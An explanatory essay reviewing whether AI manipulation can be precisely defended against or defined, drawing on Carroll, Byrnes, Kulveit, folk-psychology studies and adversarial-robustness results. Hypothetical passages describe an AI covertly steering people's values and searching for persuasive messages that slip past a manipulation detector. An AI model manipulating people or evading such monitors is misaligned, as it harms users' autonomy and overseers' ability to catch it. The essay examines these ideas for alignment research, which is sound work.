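But an incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on the incentive, and an untrained system could in principle do something highly manipulative by chance. Still, Carroll and colleagues expect incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice.

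Requiring intent excludes the flukes. On their account, a system intends a behaviour if you can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One version they review requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. In this sense, the adviser intends you to stop buying sausages, whichever method it uses. But researchers disagree about how to measure intent, and many of today's systems have no explicit world model or list of goals to inspect.

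Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a requirement for manipulation. They call influence you know about persuasion if you agree to it and coercion if you don't. So the adviser could make the pig stories acceptable by saying beforehand, "I chose these because I expect them to put you off sausages," as long as you agreed to listen. That result is attractive but hard to reconcile with nagging, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a manipulative tactic. Irving's nagging is obvious to Tonya and unwelcome, so it would count as coercion even though he doesn't threaten her.

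It also isn't clear what the person has to be unaware of. You might know that the adviser chose the stories but not how it predicted your reaction, or how its developers trained it. Hardly anyone understands the recommender systems they use every day, so if not knowing how a system works is enough to make its influence covert, nearly everything those systems do is covert.

Harm is the axis that most clearly needs a value judgement. Carroll and colleagues say that people may agree on simple cases, but that deciding which changes in belief or preference are harmful will be politically fraught in realistic ones. Some researchers have therefore proposed leaving harm out and counting all intentional influence as manipulation. That would include a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more, which has to change what students believe to be useful. People can also ask to be influenced,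 as when someone wants a recommender to get them to study more maths.

Even the axes that seem free of values depend on how a learner divides the world. To draw a causal influence diagram, you have to choose its parts, and people naturally use separate parts for a person's beliefs, the person's preferences and the AI system. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI may not divide the world this way. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence anyone's mind, even if it does influence someone's mind. Such a learner could have incentives and plans that people would describe as manipulative, without having the parts from which people build the concept.

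### When everyone reaches the same conclusion

Only the fourth definition in the table clearly separates the closed shop from both of the adviser's other tactics. Under this definition, good counsel gives you information without being designed to make you want or decide any particular thing. To apply it, a learner must be able to tell whether an influencer is aiming at a conclusion.

One commenter proposes testing for manipulation by checking whether the outcome depends on the person being spoken to. Suppose an AI wants everyone to favour a future full of pink ponies. It will adapt its arguments to bring each listener to that conclusion, including people who hate horses, so you can predict how every conversation will end without knowing anything about the listener. If the AI is giving real counsel, you would need to know the listener to predict the outcome, because different people will draw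 different conclusions.

You can put numbers on this. Suppose 100 clients ask an adviser to help them choose between savings plans A and B, and that 50 start out favouring each. After talking to the adviser, 90% of each group choose the plan they favoured at the start, so 45 people stay with A, 45 stay with B, and five switch in each direction. Half of all the clients end up with A, so before you know anything about a client you have 1 bit of uncertainty about the choice. If you learn which plan the client favoured at the start, your remaining uncertainty is

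−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The starting view and the outcome therefore share about 0.53 bits of information. Now suppose the adviser earns a commission on A and talks all 100 clients into it. You know each client's outcome without knowing their starting view, so the two share 0 bits.

The measure needs no information about anyone's morals, and it flags the adviser on commission. Unfortunately, it also flags a good arithmetic teacher. If half of a class first thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 and the other half thinks it is 56, a good teacher will have them all saying 56 by the end of the lesson and will score 0 bits. The news that the shop is closed will also score 0 bits if half of the listeners were planning to go today and all of them now go tomorrow.

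High scores aren't reliable either. A flatterer who calls every client's first choice brilliant, and leaves them all with it, scores 1 bit. An adviser who talks every client out of the plan they favoured and into the other one also scores 1 bit.

The commenter says that a formal version would need a better account of what it means to depend on the person. The proposal is also about how the influencer makes decisions, so a record of the words alone can't show whether the influence was manipulation. When I tell you that a slot machine is faulty and pays out extra jackpots, I am counselling you if I believe playing it is a good idea, and manipulating you if I know you will run out of money first, even though the machine is the same in both cases.

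You could try to save the idea by changing the influencer's wishes instead of the target. Influence then looks manipulative if your decision would change with those wishes while the facts and your character stayed the same. An honest adviser would still tell you the shop was closed if it wanted you to buy something else. The adviser that told you about the pigs would have told you true stories about struggling pig farmers instead if it had wanted you to buy more sausages. This test classes the pig stories as manipulation, but not the arithmetic teacher's lessons. But it also classes a defence lawyer's arguments as manipulation, because they would be quite different if she worked for the prosecution. Most people consider her work persuasion, because everyone in court knows which side she is on.

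### Explaining something without steering the listener

Another commenter proposes that an AI should aim to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments, without trying to influence what they conclude from them. Suppose an AI discovered strong evidence that AI systems were misaligned. It would work hard to explain the evidence, but if its overseers fully understood the explanation and still dismissed it because of some bias, the AI wouldn't try to change their minds.

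The arithmetic teacher meets the standard in this proposal because she wants her pupils to understand multiplication, and the right answer follows from that understanding. The adviser on commission does not meet it, because the adviser cares only about which plan the clients choose.

Byrnes says in his post that a good explainer must care whether people understand. This also counts against the general idea that an AI should have no stake in what people end up wanting. Byrnes wants an AI that behaves like a disagreeable nerd, noticing where people are confused and working out how to set them straight. That already involves planning to change someone's mind. The plan is nominally about beliefs, but he points out that beliefs and desires are entangled, so an AI that steers one will also steer the other.

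The commenter's proposal accepts that the AI should care about understanding, so the objection has force only where understanding can't be separated from the conclusion. In arithmetic they can't be separated, and nobody minds. People disagree about whether they can be separated in the case of the pig stories. The animal-welfare campaigner might say that anyone who hears the stories and feels nothing for pigs hasn't really understood them. The farmer might say that you can understand how a pig suffers and still buy pork. An adviser that aimed only at understanding would have to side with one of them before it knew when to stop.

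An explainer can also be wrong. Another commenter points out that a well-meaning believer in a conspiracy theory behaves exactly like the disagreeable nerd, and may be unable to tell which of the two they are. It might also matter whether the listener asked to hear about the subject and how much is at stake. The commenter thinks people are more willing to accept a hard push, even from someone who isn't certain, if doing nothing would have severe enough consequences.

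One participant still likes the idea of an AI that doesn't try to influence people's beliefs, but proposes some exceptions. The AI could help companies understand the risks of AI. It could also answer requests for help with the document that sets out how an AI model should behave, as long as it ignored how its answers might later affect that document. If it thought the default reading would turn out badly, it should leave a note explaining why, and shouldn't frame the discussion to get its way. These rules may well be sensible, but they depend on which decisions people want to keep for themselves, so a mind that had never dealt with people would have little reason to arrive at them.

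## The case that the boundary rests on human values and a mistaken picture of free will

None of the definitions that avoid human values matched what people mean by manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that this is because people rely on a false idea of where desires come from to distinguish manipulation from counsel, his word for good influence. If he is right, there may be no precise concept to define.

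### A will with nothing behind it

The argument starts from our habit of treating feelings as properties of things, as when we call a nappy disgusting. Byrnes thinks we do something similar with surprise. When a person or an animal keeps surprising us, we treat its unpredictability as part of its nature rather than a gap in our knowledge. This impression has little to do with whether something is physically predictable. Homer Simpson seems alive even in a repeat, which is the same every time, while a Geiger counter seems mechanical even though its clicks can't be predicted.

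If you watch someone drink coffee, you can't predict the exact path of their hand, but you can predict that the coffee will reach their mouth, and you explain this by saying that they want it. People ordinarily think of this desire as having no cause. They think of themselves in the same way, imagining a self whose uncaused desires start chains of events.

This would explain why learning what causes our choices can feel threatening. An empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that makes you want food, and someone who thinks about this may feel slightly like a puppet. On Byrnes's account, the more confidently you can predict your lunch from the hormone, the less the lunch seems to be your own free choice.

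People then identify manipulation by tracing an act back to its origin. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People trace the press back to Bob's will and see Ahmed as Bob's instrument. They assign responsibility the same way, so if Bob brainwashes Ahmed into wanting to rob a bank, they hold Bob at least partly responsible for the robbery.

People using this method can disagree about the adviser who wants you to stop buying sausages. If the adviser lies about the price, nearly everyone will trace your decision back to it. If it tells you true stories about pigs, one person may stop at your own compassion, and another may go one step further back, to the adviser's choice of stories. Byrnes would say the chain doesn't really stop at either place, because even your deepest desires depend on your biology and circumstances, and so do the desires of whoever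 influenced you. A learner with accurate concepts would therefore find no uncaused will in you for the adviser to override.

### Why better prediction might dissolve the concept

Byrnes expects very capable AI systems to end up with true beliefs and with concepts that closely match the world. He argues that the better such a system can model someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether that person is exercising agency or being manipulated. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether they are letting the rocks express themselves. He suspects that increasingly competent systems will see people similarly, as things that respond predictably to whatever anyone does to them.

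Suppose the adviser knows there is a 95% chance you will give up sausages if it tells you the pig stories, a 10% chance if it says nothing, and a 2% chance if it tells you about struggling farmers. An adviser that couldn't predict you could leave the outcome open by saying nothing, but this one knows that if it stays silent, you will probably keep eating sausages. It could refuse to think about the consequences, but Byrnes says that this is a different thing. This version of the argument needs only an influencer that can foresee the results of everything it might do, not a theory of the will.

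But the adviser could still choose either by asking what you need to know to shop well or by looking for the option with the percentage it likes best. Someone who could inspect its planning could tell these policies apart, however accurate its predictions were. Knowing where you will end up doesn't force the adviser to aim for a particular result.

Philosophers have a similar argument about responsibility, called the Manipulation Argument. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, explains that it usually begins with someone in a deterministic universe, where earlier events fix everything that happens later. A manipulator gets this person to do something, perhaps by operating on his brain, and intuitively he isn't responsible for it. But if there is no relevant difference between him and a typical person in the same universe, then nobody there is responsible for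 anything. Byrnes makes much the same comparison but draws a conclusion about the concept of manipulation rather than about responsibility. Both arguments depend on the claim that surgery and an ordinary upbringing don't differ in any relevant way.

Many people accept that their decisions have causes and still talk about manipulation without difficulty, which might seem to count against this argument. Byrnes responds with a comparison to the moon, which seems to follow him when he walks at night. His visual sense of its distance is wrong, but he could still work at NASA and calculate lunar trajectories. An early AI system might likewise pick up the human picture of the will and do a lot of useful work with it.

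He doesn't find this very comforting, though. At NASA he would rely on physics and ignore his visual impression of the moon. An AI system that became very good at predicting people would presumably also rely on its accurate model of them and ignore the folk picture. The concept of manipulation belongs to the folk picture, so it might have no effect on the system's plans.

### A word that follows approval

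The second part of the case is that people tend to say "counsel" when an influence seems good to them and "manipulation" when it seems bad. Byrnes calls this an emotive conjugation, a choice between words for the same conduct that depends on the speaker's attitude, as when I call myself thrifty and you stingy. He points out that people write books with titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, but don't advertise the same advice as a way to manipulate people into liking you.

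Approval may also affect what people see as the cause of their choices. Byrnes thinks people tend to see a motive they like as their own and an unwelcome one as an urge that undermines their will. So if you are glad you gave up pork, you may say the stories awakened a compassion you already had, but if you miss pork, you may say the adviser manipulated you.

Research on blame indirectly supports this. *Forget the Folk*, a set of psychological studies, starts from the idea that people mainly want to go on holding each other responsible and adjust their assumptions about free will accordingly. In one study, researchers had participants read an argument that people have a particular kind of free will, told them to assume it was correct, and asked whether it made sense to hold people responsible in general, to blame someone or to praise someone. This research is about responsibility, so it doesn't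 show that people's use of the word "manipulation" depends on what they approve of. But if people adjust their idea of the will when they want to blame someone, they could easily do the same when they decide whose will an act came from.

Because the label "manipulation" is flexible, an influencer can interpret it in its own favour, even when judging its own conduct. Byrnes imagines an AI system that wants to follow social norms, avoid manipulating people, and increase the number of paperclips. It might gradually persuade people to adopt norms that favour paperclips, and its desire not to manipulate them would not stop it, because it would regard everything it did as helpful counsel.

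Relying on the target's opinion doesn't solve the problem. Byrnes notes that someone who has been brainwashed will be happy about it afterwards, so ideally the target should judge beforehand. A commenter adds that an AI system pursuing a future full of pink ponies could search for a way of talking to him that he would never recognise as manipulative at the time, though he can see now that he would object to it. Another participant replies that people could tell the system to report anything they might consider manipulative, and that a system that truly wanted to follow instructions wouldn't look for ways around this one. The first commenter worries that the system would steer people away from giving the instruction at all. By this point they mostly disagree about the system's motives, and both assume that it can predict what people would call manipulation.

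A word can express approval or disapproval and still describe something. "Thrifty" and "stingy" express opposite attitudes, but neither fits someone who spends freely. Similarly, "manipulation" might pick out a real kind of influence that people name differently depending on whether they like it. The emotive conjugation shows that the label isn't purely descriptive, but not that it has no descriptive content.

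### Goals that nobody has settled

Byrnes objects to a natural defense of the distinction, which is that counsel helps you do what you want, while manipulation gets you to do what the influencer wants. He argues that people are still working out what they want, and that what they come to want depends on what happens to them along the way.

Another commenter describes a case in which experiences shift how much someone cares about cats or dogs, and later experiences have less effect than earlier ones. You can adapt this to the adviser. Suppose the first story you hear changes your concern for pigs by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on. Stories about pigs raise it and stories about farmers lower it. If you hear five pig stories followed by five farmer stories, the total change is

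(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32) − (1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + 1/512 + 1/1024) ≈ +0.94

If you hear the farmer stories first, the change is about −0.94. The ten stories are the same either way, and all may be true, but the adviser decides where you end up by choosing the order. It can't avoid the problem by giving you what you want, because what you want depends on the order it picks. Some people would appeal to what you would conclude after ideal reflection, but Byrnes doubts that this has a well-defined answer.

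This is probably the most serious part of his case, because it would still apply if everyone had an accurate picture of free will. But it doesn't apply to every case. You already want to avoid overpaying for sausages, and no plausible order of stories would change that, so the lie about the price goes against a goal you clearly have.

### What Byrnes concludes

Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no True Name, or at least none that would be useful in practice for alignment, and he suspects the same of empowerment, agency, corrigibility and responsibility, among other concepts. By contrast, although he can't define a sock mathematically, he is almost certain that somebody could in principle formalize his intuitive idea of one. He thinks nobody should be that confident about manipulation.

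He also wants a definition he can use in his work on AI systems that would learn and form motives somewhat as human brains do. He knows how to give such a system only a limited range of goals, mostly simple and concrete ones, so a correct definition could still be too abstract for him to use. This is partly why he rejects Harms's proposal to leave alone what people value for its own sake. He declines to say whether his conclusions apply to language models.

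This is all consistent with people recognising clear cases of manipulation. Byrnes gives Bob's lie about the button as an example and expects readers to agree. One commenter complains that others in the discussion treat the subject as an unsolvable mess despite such cases. Another accepts that the problem has no solution in the limit, but thinks people can make the necessary judgement calls and get a future they like very much.

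Byrnes considers letting an AI system learn people's overall sense of which interactions are good and act on it. He sees this as giving up on a True Name. He isn't sure how well it would work, because a system with strong goals of its own might slowly change the human judgement that is supposed to restrain it.

### Can the distinction survive without an uncaused will?

Several replies try to keep the boundary and drop the mistaken picture of free will. One comes from a defender of compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do. This commenter says that Bob manipulates Ahmed when he gets Ahmed to act against Ahmed's own wishes and in favour of Bob's. Wishes can have causes, so this definition doesn't need an uncaused will.

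Byrnes largely agrees with the commenter about how people make decisions. In an earlier series on how people model themselves, he wrote that deterministic laws of physics would predict that a person will think things over, consider their goals and then decide. When the commenter called this a reinvention of compatibilism, Byrnes replied that he had never meant to present it as original. He and the commenter disagree about what people have in mind when they talk about the will.

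We can also trace an act to its origin without assuming that the origin is uncaused. *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?* (Taylor and Maranges, 2020) uses sunburn as an example of a concept that depends on history. Two burns can look identical, but only the one that came from the sun is a sunburn. The sun's heat has causes too, and nobody thinks this makes sunburn a confused idea. Perhaps a manipulated choice is similarly one that came from someone else's plan for you, whatever caused the plan. But your choice to see a doctor may also come from a friend's plan for you, so this definition needs another condition to separate manipulation from good advice.

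Andrei Buckareff gives a more detailed answer to the Manipulation Argument in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. He argues that a manipulator who intervenes directly changes the kind of causal process involved, so that the target no longer exercises agency at all. This would give a learner a causal difference to look for between brain surgery and an ordinary decision. It is less helpful with the pig stories, which work through your own understanding and sympathy.

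Another commenter describes the will as an appetite for whatever a person's reason perceives as good. On this view, counsel helps someone reason more clearly about what is good, while manipulation misdirects them, usually by deceiving them or bypassing their reason. A parent who persuades a child to choose education over drugs is therefore not manipulating the child, even if the child wanted the drugs. This account doesn't need an uncaused will, but it does depend on what is good. The animal-welfare campaigner and the pig farmer disagree about that, so they would still classify the stories differently.

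The commenter who described deception using only beliefs and preferences took this to refute the claim that non-deception has no True Name because the concept belongs to a fake picture of the mind. Byrnes replied that he hadn't meant to prove from free will alone that no True Name exists. He discusses human intuitions first so that readers will take that possibility seriously. His case that nobody has found a useful True Name depends on the rest of the post, where he goes through the alternatives one by one.

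In a similar exchange about wanting, the commenter who brought up control theory pointed out that nothing about a thermostat's goal has to be uncaused. Byrnes answered that a muddled everyday concept can exist alongside a well-defined one that captures many of the same connotations. He thinks it's pointless to argue whether the first is "really" an imperfect version of the second. He adds that the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a compatibilist account of free will in a 1984 book, but wrote in a new preface in 2015 that perhaps he should have said all along that we should abandon the term.

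This concession is important because, if a sound concept can exist alongside a muddled one, showing that the everyday idea of manipulation is muddled doesn't show that a capable learner would find no sound concept close to it. The free-will argument explains why people might be wrong to assume a precise definition exists, but whether one does depends on how well the alternatives work.

The comparison with temperature also makes the claim about prediction look weaker. Byrnes raises this comparison and credits the example to Wentworth. An omniscient observer would track the velocity of every particle in a gas and have no need for temperature, yet temperature is still a good concept. Agency may likewise be a good concept for observers who can't predict everything. Byrnes answers with his objection to Vingean agency, that a brainwashed person would still count as an agent.

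That answer is right about agency, but it doesn't refute the general point. A concept isn't confused just because a better predictor could do without it. Another commenter argues that it makes sense for an evolved animal to sort its surroundings into things whose movements are easy to predict, like rocks, and things whose aims are easier to predict than their movements, like other animals. An AI system with limited computing power might have to summarise people too, even if it predicted them far better than we can. A defender of this approach grants that agents in this sense "vanish in the limit of cognition", so it matters how close a system is to that limit when it deals with its overseers.

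### Do people trace manipulated acts to someone else?

Byrnes claims that people trace a manipulated act to the manipulator and that they think of the will as uncaused. Researchers can test these claims separately, and there is good evidence for the first.

Taylor and Maranges ran three experiments on how people judge manipulated agents. Participants read about a cruel woman called Sally. In one version, she had become cruel without being manipulated. In the other, she had worked to become a good person, but psychologists then reversed her character, making her nearly a psychological duplicate of the first Sally. In one comparison, about 96% of participants agreed that the unmanipulated Sally was morally responsible, while only about 33% agreed that the manipulated Sally was. About 94% agreed that the unmanipulated Sally deserved punishment, compared with about 33% for the manipulated Sally.

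Taylor and Maranges found that a perceived loss of free will accounted for the lower ratings of responsibility, while a perceived change in who Sally was did not. This fits Byrnes's account well. But the good Sally had also tried to improve herself, and the researchers acknowledge that such efforts can affect judgements of blame. A third of the participants also still held her responsible, so people disagree even about this extreme case.

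Less exotic influence has a similar effect. Yale Daily News reports a five-part study in which a third party controlled a situation and so caused someone to do something immoral. Participants blamed that person less when the third party had intended the result, even though the constraint on the person was the same. The first of seven experiments in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) also replicated the finding that people hold someone less responsible for an act when that person was manipulated. So people's judgements seem to depend on whether somebody planned the act. None of these results shows that people regard the planner's own will as uncaused.

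Researchers writing for Medical Xpress (2023) expected people who saw more manipulation to believe less in their own free will, but in most of their studies they found no reliable correlation. They suggest that people don't expect the methods to work on them personally. When participants imagined themselves in the scenarios, those who imagined the manipulation more vividly also saw it as a greater intrusion. This suggests that the connection is real but depends on whether people are thinking about their own will or someone else's.

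### Do people think the will is uncaused?

Some scholars share Byrnes's view of what ordinary people believe. In a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Brian Earp presents the folk notion of free will as "an uncaused causer" and connects it with the idea of a soul. But when researchers have asked people directly, the answers have mostly been more modest.

In *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice*, Monroe and Malle asked participants what it means to have free will. Monroe reports in In-Mind's *Free will without metaphysics* that they talked about being able to make choices, acting in line with their desires and being reasonably free of coercion. In *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint*, Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele (2019) likewise found, across five experiments with 1,596 participants, that people understand free will as unconstrained conscious choice. Participants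 attributed less free will to someone when told that the person lacked a soul, but only because they thought the person was less able to make conscious decisions.

People's judgements of blame seem to depend on this ability as well. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) challenged participants' general belief in free will in six ways and found no effect on how much they blamed wrongdoers. They did find a large effect when they changed how much choice a particular wrongdoer seemed to have.

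The best evidence for Byrnes's view comes from asking people about particular cases in a deterministic universe. The philosopher Joshua May had earlier found that determinism and brainwashing both made people less willing to attribute free will. Brainwashing might have made participants think about manipulation in particular, so Shepherd (2017), in *The Folk Psychological Roots of Free Will*, replaced it with a failure of self-control. In the story, Mr Q sometimes swears when he is angry, and he will lose his job if he swears at his boss. Shepherd recruited 520 people online, gave each one of eight versions of the story and analysed 456 responses. The table shows average agreement, from 1 to 7, that Mr Q acted of his own free will.

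| Mr Q's self-control | Universe not deterministic | Deterministic universe |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious and successful | 5.51 | 4.61 |
| Unconscious and successful | 4.63 | 3.49 |
| Conscious but unsuccessful | 4.76 | 3.50 |
| Unconscious and unsuccessful | 4.45 | 2.88 |

Determinism had the largest effect, lowering agreement by about 1.2 points on average. Losing self-control and losing conscious awareness each lowered it by about 0.7 points. Shepherd concludes that the results better fit the view that people see free will and determinism as incompatible than the view that they see them as compatible. Other philosophers suspect that people misread determinism to mean that a person's thoughts don't affect what they do. Shepherd replies that if they did, determinism shouldn't have had an effect of its own once the stories made the role of consciousness clear.

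Still, participants who read about a deterministic universe in which Mr Q consciously controlled himself didn't, on the whole, deny that he had free will. They were less sure of it, but their average answer was 4.61, above the neutral 4. Rejecting determinism also doesn't require believing in an uncaused will, since causes can make an event likely without making it certain. So an uncaused will is probably at most one part of the ordinary concept of free will, and people may be able to give it up. Shepherd mentions a similar proposal by the philosopher Manuel Vargas to revise the concept to serve moral practice instead of preserving every intuition about it.

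### Is the picture Western?

Byrnes says his account of the will is somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies tend to have unusual intuitions about free will and responsibility. He also says that advanced meditators lose the idea of a self that causes their actions, but he thinks the picture they replace it with is about equally muddled. He admits that he struggles to understand non-Western views and asks readers to tell him what he is missing.

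There is little evidence on this. A large multicultural study replicated the link between believing in free will and believing that the mind is separate from the body, so at least one part of the picture isn't confined to the West. Reviewers still regard cross-cultural differences in ideas of free will as an open question, and none of the experiments on manipulated agents described here was designed to compare cultures. Views may also vary widely within the West. One commenter who grew up there says Byrnes's picture is far from his own, because he sees his choices as free and also as the product of reasons that someone could in theory write as an algorithm.

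Finding out whether all cultures picture the will as uncaused would do little to show that different minds must share the concept of manipulation. If the picture varies between cultures, people who use the word "manipulation" may not all mean the same thing by it. If everyone shares the picture, their agreement could come from a mistake that human brains are prone to make and that a mind built differently might never make.

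## The case that learners agree only while they share data and training pressures

A mind built very differently from ours could still pick up our mistakes if it learned from our writing. People and AI systems would then agree about manipulation, but their agreement would be weak evidence that other minds would share the concept. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, discusses this kind of agreement in the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, published on 15 May 2026. He thinks that agreement produced by similar pressures can be real and useful but still end when the learners' design or training changes.

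### Fins and hooves

Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors, but both needed to swim fast without wasting energy and ended up with much the same shape. Both also have a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water and look nothing like sharks. So the physics of water explains the shared shape only for animals that already have something else in common. In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023) call the range of starting points that lead to the same result a basin, and warn that it can be very hard to tell where a basin ends.

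They also distinguish convergence from inheritance. Many animals have hooves, but on their account these animals all inherited them from a common ancestor. The number of hooved species therefore shows only that hooves do no great harm, not that hooves evolved repeatedly.

Language models' agreement about manipulation seems to come more from a shared source than from independent discovery. If ten models all classify an adviser's lie about the price of sausages as manipulation, their answers aren't independent, because all ten learned from human writing, which already contains the concept. James Betker of OpenAI, quoted on Willison's blog (2024), observed that nearly every large enough model ends up at the same point after enough training on the same dataset, whatever its architecture. If he is right, agreement between such models is mainly evidence about the dataset.

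### Where manipulation enters

Some pressures apply to nearly all learners. Computation uses energy in any physical system, so every learner benefits from compressing what it knows. For this reason, Kulveit expects nearly all learners to arrive at something like the concept of an object.

Other concepts depend on how much of an environment the learners share. Kulveit imagines aliens landing on Earth. He expects them to know arithmetic, geometry and causal structure, because they live under the same physics. If they also live at about our scale and do similar things, he expects them to have categories like containers, tools, agents and markets. A creature that relies on sonar, though, will learn some different abstractions from one that relies on sight. He expects the aliens to have concepts like apples, chairs, money and promises only if they study Earth or learn from human data.

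A learner seems to acquire the concept of manipulation in stages. Shared physics gives it the idea that one thing can cause another, and a shared scale gives it the idea of agents. That may be enough to represent one agent giving another a false price. But the animal-welfare campaigner and the pig farmer disagree about whether it is manipulative to tell true stories chosen to change what people care about. A learner would probably need to study people to find the concept behind that judgement, as it would with promises.

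Living among other minds may be another source of shared concepts, narrower than being an agent but broader than learning from human data. Kulveit and rosehadshar note that higher intelligence evolved several times in social animals, including crows, elephants and whales, and that one hypothesis attributes this to the need to model one another. An alien from such a species would have good reason to notice when another's advice served the adviser. A reader replying to Kulveit's 2026 post suggests that "good" is a convergent abstraction for social primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, but perhaps not for intelligent insects that live in colonies. The same could be true of manipulation, because nestmates whose interests are nearly the same have little need to guard against each other's advice.

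Language models have never lived in such a group, though they have read a lot of writing by people who do. Another reader points out that you don't need an instinct to have the corresponding concept, since people are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic but understand both ideas. So a model could learn the concept of manipulation without anything like our resentment of it. It would then depend on human writing to learn which cases count as manipulation.

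### What happened to the image classifiers

Kulveit's main evidence comes from computer vision. An ordinary image classifier agrees with people about most photographs. But a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make it label an apple as a toaster, while a person still sees an apple, perhaps with a little noise. Kulveit concludes that the classifier's concept had always differed slightly from ours, and that ordinary photographs hadn't revealed the difference.

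Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suspected that ordinary training leaves out part of how people see. A classifier learns from sharp, still pictures, while a person sees an object as a stream of slightly different views. They gave their classifier four versions of each picture at once, with resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, and added noise, small shifts and changes of colour. They also combined the outputs of layers throughout the network, because a change to a picture of a dog that makes the last layer classify it as a car usually leaves the middle layers still classifying it as a dog.

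In the test, an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The best version, which was never trained on attacked pictures, still labelled about 72% of them correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

Kulveit is more interested in the changes that did fool the classifier. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the search added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the elephant green and spiky. People can easily see why these pictures fit their new labels better. Kulveit infers that learners trained on internet pictures will converge on human-like concepts of such things, provided they are designed to treat an object the same way at different scales.

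But Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed changes of up to 128 for these pictures, sixteen times the limit in the robustness test, which left much more room for a change that people could recognise. A fairer comparison starts with a plain grey image and alters it until a classifier labels it an apple. With their classifier, this produced a recognisable apple, which two networks with different training also labelled an apple. When they applied the same procedure to those two networks, only the network used to make each image labelled it an apple.

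The robustness mostly disappeared when other researchers tested it with a stronger attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with the released code and kept to the limit of 8. Under a standard suite of attacks, it was 62% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48% accurate on CIFAR-100. Their stronger attack reduced these figures to 11% and 14%.

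The standard attacks mostly follow the slope of the classifier's score towards a wrong answer. The added noise and the method of combining layers had made that slope nearly useless, although small changes to a picture could still produce wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues ran their search on a version that averaged the layers, repeated each step under many random draws of noise, and then used the resulting pictures against the real classifier. Fort found a bug in their first report that let the attack exceed the limit, and the figures here come from the corrected version.

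Some of the successful changes made sense to people, including one that turned a cat into a dog, but others didn't. Kulveit doesn't discuss this re-evaluation, which first appeared about eighteen months before his post. It weakens his claim that seeing at several scales brings a classifier's concepts into line with ours. But it strengthens his point about superficial agreement, because this classifier did well against a standard attack and still disagreed with people once somebody searched properly.

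### What this predicts about manipulation

Images differ greatly from arguments, so none of these percentages measures how often a language model would misjudge an attempt at influence. But the reason for the failure applies beyond images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan distinguish agreement in most cases, which a fixed test can check, from agreement in all cases, which you can check only by looking for exceptions.

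Suppose the adviser can think of 100 messages that would put you off sausages and that people would call manipulative. Its developers have installed a detector that catches 98% of such messages. If the adviser picks one of the 100 at random, it has a 2% chance of getting past the detector. If it can try all 100 on the detector first, and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

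1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, and the numbers are invented to illustrate only how much the search matters. The adviser could manipulate you without wanting to, just by searching for the most effective message that the detector allows. A system trained to change people's choices while avoiding the detector's penalty would be under pressure to search this way.

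If Kulveit's hypothesis is right, people and language models should agree about familiar cases such as the false price, because the models learned from human text and from training that rewards answers people approve of. They should disagree most where a system has searched for ways to influence people that a detector doesn't flag. Training on approval could make those cases harder to find, because if the raters liked the pig stories, a model trained on their ratings might learn to treat such stories as good advice.

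A second language model might not help much in checking a first model's judgment that a message isn't manipulative. Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that pictures designed to fool one classifier often fool others, including some with a different architecture, but fool people far less. If manipulation detectors behave similarly, a message that gets past one model may get past several, and their agreement would make the message look safer than it is.

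Including the search in the training helps with images. In adversarial training, developers alter pictures to fool the classifier, then train it on the altered pictures with the correct labels. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the notable exception among defences without a mathematical guarantee, and say the others were all eventually broken. The best adversarially trained model that Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared with theirs on CIFAR-10 kept about 74% accuracy under attack. You could train a detector of manipulation in the same way, but somebody would have to supply the correct labels. Everybody agrees that the altered picture of an apple still shows an apple, but the campaigner and the farmer would label the pig stories differently.

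Kulveit is more worried about the concept of goodness. He says that models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 lead some people to think that training can find a general and possibly natural abstraction of good, which is close to the view Davidad defends in *Dialogue*. If they are right, it may be safer to hand decisions over to such systems, and refusing may carry its own risks. If the agreement holds only under a narrow range of conditions, a model could be good in every tested situation and still go wrong once a lot depends on its judgement and something optimises hard against it. This possibility makes Kulveit uneasy about adding more reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to the later stages of training. He says he doesn't know which view is right.

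### Is this really an alternative to natural abstractions?

Several readers found it unclear how this hypothesis differs from natural abstractions. One drew a comparison with wings, which evolved many times, but only because physical laws make flight possible. Likewise, learners may converge on a concept because the world makes it useful, in which case the two hypotheses describe the same thing.

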